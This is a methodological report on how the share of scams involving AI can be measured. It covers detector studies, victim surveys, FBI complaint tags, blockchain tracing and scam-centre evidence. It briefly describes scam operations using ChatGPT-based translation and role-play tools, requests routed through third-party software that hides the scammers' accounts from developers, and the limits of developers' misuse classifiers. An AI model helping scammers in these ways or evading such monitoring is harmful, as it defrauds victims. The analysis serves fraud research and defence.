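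According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), by April 2025 AI had written 51% of the spam and 14% of business email compromise messages, in which a fraudster typically asks a company's staff to transfer money. The researchers consider both figures conservative. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, describes the study as the first academic work to quantify AI's role in such attacks.

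The design is strong because the old emails came from the same source as the new ones. The estimates would still be wrong if human writing had changed since 2022, for example because people had picked up phrases from chatbots. If such a change raised the false alarm rate by three percentage points, the 14% figure would fall by nearly three points and the 51% figure by only about one and a half. The sample also contains only emails that Barracuda caught. If AI helps emails get past the filter, the true AI-written share of all malicious emails is higher.

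*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports that 82.6% of phishing emails between September 2024 and February 2025 "incorporated artificial intelligence". That phrase could cover much more than AI-written text, and without a false-alarm rate from older mail, nobody can tell how much of the figure is error. The 51% and 14% figures are better to cite, each for its own kind of email.

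No similar study exists for encrypted chats because services such as WhatsApp have no readable copies of the messages. Email usually reaches the recipient's mail server in readable form, where companies pay firms such as Barracuda to scan it, and those firms keep the malicious messages. Researchers who started collecting chats today would also lack the older messages they need for comparison. Some donors' phones may still hold conversations from before November 2022, but the WhatsApp Explorer tool copies only two months of past messages.

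The email figures can't fill that gap because they cover a different kind of message. A spammer sends one text to thousands of strangers and benefits from having a model produce many versions of it, whereas Mark has to answer whatever Carol said five minutes ago.

### Messages that are only partly AI-made

Many scam messages are probably partly AI-made, but all of these methods assume that an item either is or isn't. Gressel and colleagues found through interviews that scam organisations were already using language models widely, alongside human operators. In the email study, attackers seemed to use AI mainly to polish their wording, and AI-written emails were no more urgent in tone than human-written ones.

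Mark's operator could write in English and have a model correct his grammar. He could type "say I miss her, mention the investment" and have it write the message. Or he could write every sentence in his own language and have it translate them. In tests on conference reviews, Liang and colleagues found that proofreading with a model barely changed their estimate of AI writing, while text expanded from an outline counted almost fully. Translation is harder to classify because the model produces every English word but the operator decides what to say.

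Pictures and videos have the same problem. The analysts in the 2024 deepfake study sometimes disagreed over whether a video was only dubbed, which they counted as real, or had AI-altered lips, which they counted as fake. Detectors were also 31% less accurate on videos that mixed real and fake faces.

It would be more informative to record what the AI did: wrote, translated, corrected, or made the voice or the face.

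## What can surveys of the public and of victims establish?

People can describe a scam call to an interviewer even if nobody recorded it, so surveys can cover every private channel at once. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) draws on 472 Americans who had lost money to a scam in 2025 or lived with someone who had. Phone calls were the main channel in 21% of these scams, text messages in 19%, emails in 17% and direct messages in 16%. Victims had reported only 13% of the scams to the Federal Trade Commission, which collects fraud complaints, or to federal law enforcement, so the survey picked up many cases that official complaint figures miss.

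The drawback is that people can report only what they noticed, and Carol never noticed the AI.

### Seeing a fake, being targeted and losing money

Pollsters ask about three different experiences: seeing a deepfake, being targeted by a scam that uses AI, and losing money to one. The most reliable polls use probability samples, in which the pollster selects people at random instead of letting them volunteer.

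Gallup, Pew Research Center (*Online Scams and Attacks in America Today*) and AP-NORC (*Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily*, 2026) have each run an American poll of this kind on scams in general, and Gallup also asked victims about AI. A British police science office commissioned a survey that covers exposure to deepfakes. Jacques (2025) describes it in *New research reveals concerning public attitudes towards non-consensual, sexual deepfakes* but does not say how the respondents were chosen.

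| Survey | Respondents | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacques | 1,700 people aged 16 and over, England and Wales | Had seen, or might have seen, a deepfake | 67% |
| Pew Research Center | 9,397 US adults, April 2025 | Had ever experienced an online scam or attack | 73% |
| AP-NORC | 1,133 US adults, February 2026 | Receive suspected scams daily | 58% |
| Gallup | 5,173 US adults, January–February 2026 | Met attempted scams daily in 2025 | 41% |
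| Gallup | The same adults | Personally lost money to a scam in 2025 | 6% |
| Gallup | The 472 with a scam in the household | The scam included AI or a deepfake | 12% |

The 67% includes people who only might have seen a deepfake and people who watched an obvious parody. It leaves out anyone who mistook a fake for the real thing, so it measures awareness better than it measures deception.

Question wording affects results even when the sampling is good. In early 2026, AP-NORC and Gallup both asked American adults about daily scam attempts. Their results differ by 17 points, far more than their margins of error (4 and 1.6 points) can explain. Both surveys let respondents decide what counted as a suspected scam.

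A loss of money is easier to define. Gallup told respondents to leave out identity theft and fraudulent card charges unless someone had personally tricked the victim. The 6% corresponds to about 15 million victims, who lost an estimated $68 billion. A few very large losses dominate that total, so the range around it is wide, from $33 billion to $114 billion. The median loss was $500 and the mean was $5,578.

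### What Gallup's 12% could mean

Gallup gave respondents a list of features and asked whether the scam included any of them. About 57 respondents, or 12%, chose "AI or a deepfake". Given sampling error alone, the true share who would give that answer could be roughly 9–15%. Twelve percent of 15 million victims would be 1.8 million Americans a year losing money to scams that they or their relatives believed involved AI.

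Gallup cautions that victims may find AI hard to detect. They may also blame AI for a scam that a person carried out unaided. The correction for a detector's mistakes works for victims too, but nobody knows how often they recognise AI or how often they wrongly blame it. A few invented pairs of rates show how much depends on them:

| AI scams that victims recognise | Other scams that victims wrongly blame on AI | True AI share if 12% report it |
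|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 5% | 16% |
| 20% | 2% | 56% |

The first row might fit calls that use a relative's cloned voice, because the victim finds out as soon as the real relative answers the phone. The last row is closer to a written romance scam. The 12% is the best available figure for what victims believe, but the true share could be much higher or lower.

### Why most of the yeses can be wrong

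False positives distort the results more in a survey of the general public, where few people have had the experience. Suppose that scammers called 1% of adults with a cloned voice last year, and that 2% of everyone else mistakenly says they got such a call. In a survey of 10,000 people, 100 would correctly say yes, and 198 of the other 9,900 would say yes by mistake. The measured rate would be about 3%, and about two thirds of the yes answers would be wrong.

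| True share targeted | Share who say yes | Yes answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 95% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 66% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 15% |

A 2% error rate is not high, since people may mistake an ordinary recorded message for a deepfake or think a call from two years ago came last year. A bigger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct these errors.

Trends are unreliable for the same reason. Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated* (2026), citing figures from the security company Malwarebytes, reports that the share of adults who say they can't tell real content from AI-made content rose from 66% in 2025 to 85% in 2026. If that growing suspicion raised the share of respondents who mistakenly answer yes from 2% to 4%, the reported share of targets would rise from 3% to 5% even with no increase in calls.

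Researchers could measure the error rate directly by phoning consenting volunteers, some with a cloned voice and some with a human caller, and surveying them all a few months later. They could also ask questions that most people can answer, such as "Did a caller sound like someone you know, and did that person later tell you they hadn't called?" This question would identify impersonation, though it would also count a human mimic on a bad line.

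### Why vendors' figures are higher

The most widely quoted figure on voice cloning is McAfee's "one in four". McAfee sells security software, and Entrepreneur's *Your Next Scam Call Could Sound Exactly Like Your Child* explains that the figure covers people who have been targeted or know someone who has. Including acquaintances can turn a small number into a large one. If scammers had targeted 2% of people, and everyone would hear about it from 13 acquaintances, the share who were targeted or knew a target would be

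1 − 0.98¹⁴ = 25%

According to Entrepreneur's headline, 77% of those who received such a call lost money. That rate would be very high for any scam. It is probably inflated because people who hung up at once never learned that the voice was a clone, so the calls that respondents could identify were mostly the ones that worked.

OECD's *AI Deepfake Voice Scams Target 1 in 4 Americans* (2026), an AI-written summary in the organisation's incident monitor, gives a similar number without the qualification. It states as fact that deepfake calls targeted a quarter of Americans in the past year. Nobody keeps a record of such calls, so a figure like this can only be based on what people believed about them.

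Other vendors ask about the respondent alone and still get high figures. Hiya's *AI is making voice fraud worse both in volume and in targeting* reports a survey of more than 12,000 people in six countries, in which 31% said they had received a deepfake voice call in the past year and another 15% didn't know. If the true share were 1%, about 30% of everyone else would have to be mistaken. That would be a high error rate, so the calls may well be more common than 1%, but the survey cannot distinguish them from robocalls.

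Truecaller's *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* (2026) has almost the same result, 29.7% of 1,614 American adults. The agreement is weak support, because similar questions invite similar mistakes. Truecaller, which makes a caller-identification app, also asked about money, and there its results can be compared with those of the probability samples:

| Lost money to a scam | Share of US adults |
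|---|---|
| Truecaller, past year | 24.8% |
| Gallup, during 2025 | 6% |
| Gallup, ever as an adult | 24% |
| AP-NORC, ever | 17% |

Truecaller found as many victims in one year as Gallup found over an adult lifetime. Careless answers can't easily explain all of this discrepancy, since a fifth of the sample would have had to say yes regardless of the truth. Small losses probably explain more of it. Digital IT News' *Truecaller Report* reports that only 7% of respondents lost more than $250. Gallup's loss figures imply that 3–4% of adults lost that much, so for losses above $250 the two surveys differ by only about a factor of two.

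Digital IT News also reports that 53% of those who lost money had received a deepfake call, compared with 22% of those whom scammers targeted without success, and treats this as a sign that AI affects who gets deceived. That may be true, but the gap could also arise because some respondents tend to answer yes to both questions, or because people who have lost money have a reason to decide afterwards that the voice was a very good fake.

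### Do national crime surveys ask about AI?

Official crime surveys use large samples and wording that stays stable for years. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Review of fraud and computer misuse statistics for England and Wales* judges the Crime Survey for England and Wales to be the most reliable source on fraud there, partly because victims report only about one fraud in seven to the police or the national reporting service. Interviewers question people aged 16 and over, mainly face to face. Around 1 in 14 adults were victims of fraud in the year to September 2025, according to the survey figures cited in the UK government's *Fraud strategy 2026 to 2029*.

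The survey has not yet produced a figure for AI. The latest detailed fraud bulletin from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), published in March 2026, does not mention AI. ONS's plans for the survey, set out in *Improving crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026), include a move towards online interviews but no question about AI, and neither does its action plan for fraud statistics. The Dutch survey reported in Statistics Netherlands' *More victims of online crime in 2024* had over 33,000 participants and sorts victims by offence, such as purchasing fraud or phishing. Police forces do count complaints in which victims mention AI, and Sims reports 956 of them in the latest British figures, but those complaints depend on the same guesswork.

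The survey of England and Wales has no question about AI, but its results put an upper limit on how much fraud a cloned voice or chatbot could have caused by talking to the victim. Of the 4.2 million incidents estimated for the year to March 2025, 79% involved no contact between victim and offender. Of the roughly 880,000 that did involve contact, 39%, or about 340,000, began with a phone call. Voice cloning could have started at most those 340,000, and probably started far fewer.

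ONS could feasibly add a question about AI, since it added questions on phishing in 2023 and tests new wording on members of the public first. The answers would still reveal little about cases like Carol's. The FCA's figures imply roughly 9,400 romance-fraud victims, or about one in 6,000 British adults, so a survey as large as the Dutch one would include five or six of them on average. Non-response could easily remove a few, as only 48% of the people selected for the English and Welsh survey now take part.

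### Asking about experiences that people hide

Victims mentioned shame, embarrassment or self-blame in 13% of the fraud incidents that ONS counted. Other victims may have been too ashamed to mention the fraud at all. Survey researchers have two well-known methods that let people admit to something without revealing it to the interviewer.

In a list experiment, the researcher splits respondents at random into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I forgot a password this year" and "I bought something second-hand". The other sees the same four plus a sensitive one: "I sent money to someone I had met only online." Everyone says how many statements are true of them, without saying which. The random split makes the groups alike on average, so any difference comes from the added statement:

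estimated share = average count with the sensitive statement − average count without it

If the averages are 1.92 and 1.90, the estimate is 2%. Unfortunately the harmless statements add a great deal of noise. With 2,000 people in two equal groups, and counts that have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is

√(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) = 0.045

or about 4.5 percentage points. The 95% range around an estimate of 2% would run from −7% to 11%, which is useless. Narrowing it to one point either way would take about 154,000 respondents.

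Careless answers also raise the estimate. Someone who picks a number at random averages 2 on a list of four statements and 2.5 on a list of five. If 4% of respondents do this, they add two percentage points to the estimate, as much as the harm itself does.

Randomised response is the technique behind the noisy phone counts described earlier. In a common version, each respondent rolls a die in secret. Anyone who rolls a one must say yes, anyone who rolls a six must say no, and everyone else answers truthfully. If *p* is the true share, then

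share of yes answers = 1/6 + (2/3)*p*

and so

*p* = 1.5 × (share of yes answers − 1/6)

If 18% say yes, *p* is 2%. This method is less noisy than a list because most people still answer the real question. But it relies on people following an odd instruction, and some who roll a one will refuse to say yes to something they didn't do. If one in ten people who roll a one says no instead, the estimate falls from 2% to −0.5%.

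For 2,000 respondents and a harm that has affected 2% of them, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.3 points | ±0.6 points |
| Randomised response with a die | 1.3 points | ±2.5 points |
| List experiment | 4.5 points | ±8.8 points |

If shame made half of all victims deny the experience when asked directly, the direct question would find a rate of 1% instead of 2%. That error is large relative to the true rate, but still smaller than the random error of either indirect method. For rare harms, a confidential form that people fill in alone is usually the better choice. The indirect methods suit common secrets, such as having ever sent intimate pictures. Neither approach can detect AI use that the victim never noticed.

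### Asking about other people

Another approach is to ask respondents about everyone they know. The anthropologist Russell Bernard and colleagues developed this method, called network scale-up, after the 1985 earthquake in Mexico City, to estimate how many people had died. It has three steps:

1. Ask each respondent how many people they know in groups whose size is on record, such as nurses or people with a certain first name. If these groups make up 1% of the population and the average respondent knows three members, the average respondent knows about 300 people.
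2. Ask how many people they know who lost money to an online romance in the past year.
3. Divide the total number of victims known by the total number of people known.

If respondents know an average of 300 people each, of whom 0.15 are victims, the estimate is 0.15/300, or 0.05% of the population. Two thousand interviews would cover about 600,000 acquaintances, many of them counted more than once, so the method can detect harms that are far too rare to measure with a direct question. McAfee's "one in four" resembles this method but doesn't divide by the number of people each respondent knows.

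Asking people about victims they know produces an undercount if victims don't tell their acquaintances, however. If victims tell one acquaintance in ten, the estimate will be a tenth of the truth. An AP-NORC poll suggests that silence on this scale is realistic. It found that 17% of adults had been scammed out of money and 51% knew someone who had. If victims told everyone they knew, a person with 300 acquaintances would know of around 50 victims, and practically everybody would know of at least one. The 51% is about what one would expect if each person had only four acquaintances who would tell them about being scammed. Some of the gap may exist because victims cluster in the same social circles, but much of it is probably due to silence.

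Isolation causes a separate error, because isolated victims have fewer acquaintances who could report them. If victims know half as many people as the average adult, the estimate halves again. Researchers can correct for both errors by asking a separate sample of victims how many people they know and how many of those know about the scam, but the most secretive victims won't take part. The method is also a poor way to ask about AI, since respondents would be passing on someone else's guess about whether it was used.

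### A harm that victims can recognise

Surveys work much better for sexual deepfakes, because a girl who sees such a picture of herself knows that it is fake, although she may not know which program made it.

UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) draws on household surveys of internet users aged 12 to 17, with about 1,000 children in each country. The Next Web's *UNICEF study finds 60% of online child sexual abuse happens on social* reports that an estimated 1.1 million children in nine of those countries said someone had used AI to make sexual imagery of them. An earlier UNICEF statement, *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026), put the number at 1.2 million children in 11 countries within a year, and as many as 1 in 25 children in some of them. Researchers get such totals by multiplying each country's survey rate by its number of children and the share of them who use the internet.

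A rate of 1 in 25 means 40 children in a sample of 1,000, with a margin of about 1.2 percentage points either way. That estimate is precise enough to be useful and well above a plausible rate of mistaken answers. If a country's true rate were 1 in 200, only five children in a sample that size would correctly answer yes, and a few mistaken answers could double the figure. The surveys cannot yet show a trend, because the first round, in 2020 and 2021, did not include the question.

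Official records would have missed nearly all of this abuse. Across every form of online sexual abuse in the study, children or their families reported fewer than 1% of cases to the police, a social worker or a helpline.

The estimates are still likely to be too low, because victims can't report pictures they have never seen. The American child-safety group Thorn surveyed about 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, and 1 in 17 said they had been targeted, according to PBS's *How AI is being used to create explicit deepfake images*. But Education Week (2025) reports that 27% of the respondents who had made such images said they had not shared them, so some of the people depicted may not know the images exist.

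Britain could soon produce comparable figures. ONS (2026) questioned 6,031 children for a new online crime survey and reported that 12% of those aged 13 to 15 had received a sexual message in the past year. It published nothing on AI-made images but plans to add questions on victimisation. A question about such images is one AI question that most respondents could answer.

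## What do crime reports, payment records and evidence from scam centres add?

Victims who report a fraud usually know how much money they lost and where they sent it, even if they don't know who or what wrote the messages. The largest public collection of such reports comes from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI's website for reporting online crime. According to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, 26% more than the year before.

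The FBI began tagging complaints as AI-related in 2025. It tagged 22,364 complaints (2.2% of the total), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total).

### What the AI tag means

A complaint gets the AI tag if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". IC3 analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add details such as the crime type, so the tag depends on what the victim wrote and whether an analyst noticed it. The definition doesn't require anyone to test the messages for AI use.

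This can produce both false negatives and false positives. Carol would not have mentioned AI, but somebody who put their savings into a fake "AI trading robot" would have, even if a person wrote the whole sales pitch. False positives could be common, because investment fraud accounts for 71% of the AI-tagged losses.

| Crime type | Complaints | Share tagged as AI | Share of losses tagged as AI |
|---|---|---|---|
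| Investment | 72,984 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Employment | 24,688 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Confidence and romance | 23,159 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Tech and customer support | 47,794 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

The FBI argues that the small AI share of investment losses demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the share would be just as small if AI had played no part in the other cases. The last row is better evidence that victims fail to notice AI. Only 0.5% of complaints about business email compromise mention AI, while Barracuda's detectors attributed 14% of such emails to it. The two figures cover different sets of emails, because the FBI mostly hears about those that got past filters like Barracuda's, but a gap this large suggests that few victims notice AI.

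The average loss is also about twice as high in AI-tagged complaints as in other complaints ($39,900 against $20,300). Much of this difference arises because investment fraud, which causes large losses, is often tagged. Among investment complaints, the average loss is only 24% higher in tagged complaints than in others, and among romance complaints it is 25% lower.

### Britain's figures and the cases nobody reports

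British figures show more reports of romance fraud per adult than American ones, but smaller average losses. The FCA's numbers imply one reported victim for every 6,000 adults, with an average loss of about $14,000. The FBI received about one romance fraud complaint for every 11,500 adults, with an average loss of $40,100.

IC3's romance category can leave out some romance fraud and include other scams, so these figures do not show that romance fraud is twice as common in Britain. IC3 gives each complaint only one crime type, and Carol's case would fit two, because she met Mark as a suitor and paid for an investment. The FBI says cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, often start on dating apps. The romance category also includes calls from people pretending to be a grandchild in trouble. The British police count of complaints that mention AI and the American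 AI tag both depend on victims' guesses, so agreement between the two countries' AI shares would not confirm either.

Most victims never complain to the authorities; the reporting rate in Gallup's survey was 13%. Dividing the FBI's $20.9 billion by that rate gives $160 billion, probably an overestimate because people who lose a lot are more likely to report it. The average loss was $20,699 in IC3 complaints, compared with $5,578 in Gallup's survey, and Gallup estimated the total at $68 billion.

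Other estimates of total losses differ just as much:

| Estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Reports to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | US fraud, 2024 | $12.5 billion |
| FTC estimate including unreported losses | US fraud, 2024 | Nearly $200 billion |
| UN Office on Drugs and Crime | Romance and cryptocurrency scams of the kind run from scam compounds, 2025 | $88.3–114.1 billion |

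The first figure comes from C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026), a study of scammers' software by a security non-profit. The second comes from the Associated Press's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), and the third from ABC News's *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026). The FTC's correction for unreported cases multiplies the reported losses by 16, so the total depends far more on that correction than on the complaints. None of these corrections measures AI use, and AI's share among victims who did not report could be higher or lower than 2.2%.

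### Following the money

Payment records can reveal victims who never complained. Once one victim reports a scam, their bank can identify the account that received the money, and the bank that holds that account can see who else paid into it. Banks rarely publish such data in a form researchers can use. When the consulting firm Deloitte forecast American losses from payments that victims are tricked into making, it started from FTC complaints instead of bank records.

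Changes in the rules also affect bank figures. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into making a payment. This gives victims a new reason to report the fraud, so a rise in recorded cases after that date could be partly due to more reporting. Banks also can't tell from a transfer whether a person or a model persuaded the customer to make it.

Cryptocurrency is easier to study from outside, because anyone can read its transaction record, the blockchain. It also matters a great deal for fraud. IC3 complaints that mention cryptocurrency account for $11.4 billion, or 54% of all reported losses. A tracing company can use the record to compare scams that bought AI tools with scams that didn't:

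1. The blockchain lists each transfer with its amount, its time and the addresses involved, but no names.
2. The company groups addresses that one party seems to control, for example because they jointly funded a single transfer.
3. It labels some groups as scams, using victims' reports and other evidence, and labels others as sellers of AI tools such as face-swapping software.
4. It looks for payments from scams to these sellers, and compares the income of the scams that paid them with the income of the rest.

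Chainalysis, a large tracing company, published a comparison of this kind in 2026. The results below are its own figures, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* and the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog report them:

| | Scams linked to AI sellers | Other scams | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per operation | $3.2 million | $719,000 | 4.5 |
| Income per day | $4,838 | $518 | 9.3 |
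| Transfers received per day | 35.1 | 3.89 | 9.0 |

The linked scams received an average of $138 per transfer and the others $133, based on dividing daily income by daily transfers. If those numbers are right, the linked scams earned more because they received many more payments, which were only slightly larger on average.

However, the figures are hard to reconcile. At $518 a day, an ordinary scam would need nearly four years to take in $719,000. Investment Executive, a trade publication, reports Chainalysis's average loss per scam payment in 2025 as $2,764, about twenty times $138. Some of the daily figures may be medians and the totals means, which a few huge scams would raise. The ratios are best treated as rough.

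### Did AI earn the extra money?

It is easy to read the comparison as showing that AI makes a scam 4.5 times as profitable. But larger gangs both earn more and buy more tools. Suppose that AI adds nothing at all, and that a large gang takes $5 million and a small one $500,000 whether or not they use it. If large gangs are much likelier to buy AI tools, the result could look like this:

| | Bought AI tools | Did not | Income of each |
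|---|---|---|---|
| Large gangs | 60 | 50 | $5 million |
| Small gangs | 40 | 950 | $500,000 |
| Average income | $3.2 million | $725,000 | |

The buyers earn 4.4 times as much as the others, almost the same ratio as Chainalysis found, and the uplift is zero.

The tracing method could exaggerate the gap further, because a scam that makes thousands of transfers has more chances of making one that the company can connect to an AI seller. But a gang that pays for a chatbot by credit card, or runs an open-weight model for free, leaves no such payment on the blockchain and is counted among the "other scams". If AI does raise income, this would make the measured gap too small.

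Chainalysis could run a much better test with the data it already has, because the blockchain records when each gang first paid an AI seller. Suppose a group of gangs took in $2,000 a day before that payment and $4,000 a day after it, while similar gangs that had not yet paid an AI seller went from $2,000 to $3,500 over the same months. AI would then account for about $500 of the $2,000 rise. This comparison would remove the effect of permanent differences between large and small gangs, but it could still mislead if gangs tend to buy software at the same time as they hire more staff.

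Burns Koven (2026), testifying for Chainalysis before a US Senate committee, made the more modest claim that blockchain data can provide information about the supply chain behind scams. The comparison supports this claim well, because payments to AI sellers are good evidence that scammers buy these tools, regardless of how much the tools help them.

### Inside the scam centres

In June 2026 the Associated Press (AP) and the American documentary series *Frontline* published an investigation into how scam centres in Southeast Asia use American technology. One witness, Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, was a trafficking victim forced to work in a centre in Myanmar, where he posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. He told AP that he chatted with more than 100 people in a typical shift, using software with American AI models built in. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted about 50,000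 people in at least 17 countries in a single month. That is about 1,700 a day, so most of them can't have received much more than an opening message.

The Associated Press' *Methodology for AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation* lists tens of thousands of leaked files, videos and photographs, along with interviews with 58 victims and three dozen current and former scammers. The journalists also analysed 202,013 internet connections from devices at four compounds. The connection records show which internet companies carried the traffic, but not whether anyone was using AI.

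The evidence on AI comes mainly from the witnesses and the software. C4ADS worked with AP to examine three programs that scammers in Myanmar or the Philippines had used, or that belonged to the same suite:

| Program | What it does | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| KT Smart Translation | Translates chats in over 100 languages and helps users play a role | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Gemini, among others |
| SCRM Champion | Manages chats on 15 platforms from one screen, suggests or sends replies, tracks targets | OpenAI models, possibly others |
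| CloudSeven | Monitors workers' screens and reports on their performance | Code for connecting to more than 20 models and providers |

The chat programs would suit Mark's operator, who could tell KT's role-play chatbot about an engineer's work and have it help him answer Carol's questions. But the code shows only what a program can do, not how often anyone used each feature. C4ADS also couldn't read all of the code, because SCRM Champion's was encrypted, and it couldn't tell which models, if any, CloudSeven's monitoring component used.

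AP had the tracing company TRM Labs follow payments for the programs, and it found that the scammers who bought them had taken in tens of millions of dollars. This figure is the buyers' income, so it has the same weakness as the Chainalysis comparison, and there is no group of non-buyers to compare it with. The Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation* notes that the software also has legitimate uses, so its sales figures would not show the number of scammers.

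These programs make misuse harder to measure for AI developers too. If Mark's operator writes through KT, the requests may reach OpenAI from a translation business with many customers, and the operator may have no OpenAI account. OpenAI banned three accounts after AP shared what it had found.

### What scam workers report

Gressel and colleagues spoke to many more insiders than AP did, including 115 low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 people in higher positions, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. They found these insiders through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts between 2022 and 2025.

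Frank on Fraud (2025), a blog that summarises the study, describes three everyday uses of language models. Workers use them to rewrite messages in a particular style, such as that of an upper-class professional, to translate, and to write replies that draw on what the target said earlier, which they do by pasting in the whole chat history. The workers used ChatGPT because their bosses feared that Chinese models would expose them to government surveillance. A former worker at the KK Park compound in Myanmar gave a similar account of ChatGPT in Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025). OpenAI likewise says that the scam networks it has banned mostly used AI to work faster and at larger scale.

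Witnesses who don't know each other describe the same uses, which is good evidence that these uses are real and fairly common, but their accounts can't be turned into a percentage. The people interviewed had left the compounds or were safe enough to talk, and those a charity helped may have worked in different places from those it never reached. Some of the interviews also took place in 2022, before or just after ChatGPT was released.

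In a division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of staff made first contact with targets or built up their trust, work that Gressel and colleagues judge could readily be automated. The 87% is a share of jobs that AI might do in future and doesn't measure how many messages AI writes now.

The interviews also provide some evidence of what scammers could do without AI. A Malaysian survivor described having scripted dialogues to copy and paste, and training in how to manipulate people. New workers could therefore carry on a convincing romance without AI, at least in a language they knew. This suggests that AI may help scammers more by translating than by writing, because a script in Chinese is no use with a target who reads only Spanish.

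### What criminals discuss on forums

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, covering over 15 years. They found a lot of interest in generative AI but little disruption. Generative AI mainly affected work that criminals had already largely automated, such as running social media bots and manipulating search results, and some romance scams. Most users chose ordinary commercial AI products over ones made for criminals.

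*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) reaches a compatible result on Dread, a dark-web forum. The study sorts discussion of fraud into six stages. Most discussion of AI concerned "Capability", one of the early stages. The two late stages, "Execution" and "Extraction", had only 8 AI mentions among more than 1,000 events, and their first AI mentions appeared 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release.

AI is routine in the compounds but almost absent from posts on Dread about the late stages of fraud, probably largely because these are different criminals. Hughes and colleagues set out to study the cybercrime underground, not organised crime groups, and a trafficked worker in a guarded building has little reason to discuss methods on a forum. Posts also reflect what people find worth discussing. *All the Pieces Matter!* found that AI had become an unremarkable subject where it was common, and somebody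 who uses a chatbot every day may stop mentioning it. Eight mentions in 1,000 is therefore weak evidence that only 0.8% of frauds used AI at those stages.

Seized computers would be better evidence than interviews or posts. Cambodia says it raided 624 suspected scam sites between July 2025 and August 2026, ABC News reported. If police let researchers randomly sample the chats and software on computers from such raids, the researchers could count how many conversations had passed through a model. The sample would still cover only the compounds that police chose to raid.

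### Where the $40 billion forecast comes from

Deloitte predicted that generative AI "could enable fraud losses to reach US$40 billion" by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Articles often repeat this as a claim that AI fraud will cost Americans $40 billion by then.

The $12.3 billion for 2023 is close to the $12.5 billion that victims reported to IC3 that year for all online crime, with or without AI. The $40 billion is therefore best read as a forecast of total fraud losses, not of the part caused by AI. The figures after 2023 are assumptions. Deloitte scored each of the FBI's 26 fraud types for exposure to generative AI, then assigned growth rates under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios, using past trends and the views of its own fraud specialists. The stated growth of 32% a year would also give about $37 billion rather than $40 billion.

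So far the predicted total looks fairly accurate. Growth of 32% a year would have brought losses to $21.4 billion in 2025, and the FBI's figure was $20.9 billion. But this is not evidence that AI drove the increase. Reported losses grew by about 57% a year from 2020 to 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed, and by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. A forecast that ignored AI and extended the earlier trend would have predicted even larger losses.

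Deloitte's forecast for email fraud allows a more specific test, and so far it is much less accurate. In the aggressive scenario, losses from AI-generated email fraud alone reach $11.5 billion by 2027. Losses from all business email compromise were about $2.7 billion in 2022 and $3.0 billion in 2025, and complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $30 million of the 2025 total.

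## What do AI developers' threat reports show, and what do they leave out?

Victims, banks and police can rarely tell whether a scammer used AI, but the company that runs the model often can, because using its hosted service leaves a record. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish threat reports describing some of the misuse they have found and stopped on their own services.

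### From a suspicious prompt to a published case

A case begins with either an outside tip or a flag from a classifier, a program that scores conversations for signs of abuse. Scammers are hard to flag because they mostly ask for ordinary things. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a grey zone, where a request to translate a text or build a website could be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

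Scams are also rare among all conversations, so a classifier's false alarms outnumber its correct detections, as a deepfake detector's do. If one conversation in 25,000 belongs to a scam, a classifier that catches 90% of scam conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag about 28 innocent conversations for every scam conversation it caught.

Investigators can use a tip to decide where to look. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations, which are campaigns to sway opinion run by people who hide who they are. Two of the nine investigations began with tips from outsiders. Investigators from the All Eyes on Wagner project reported a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI warned Anthropic about an operator in Kenya.

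Investigators then try to establish which accounts belong together and who runs them. They use language, working hours, shared infrastructure and details that users carelessly disclose. In one Cambodian network, users asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". The developer also searches the open web for text its model wrote, bans the accounts, passes details to other companies and the authorities, and improves its detectors. Finally, it decides which cases to publish. Anthropic cautions that it publishes the most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse".

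A misuser therefore appears in a threat report only if somebody noticed them, investigators could work out what they were doing, and the company thought the case worth publishing. Large, careless or unusual operations are more likely to meet all three conditions. Mark's operator, who used one account and regularly asked for help with his English, would probably not meet any of them.

### Two scam networks from the scammers' side

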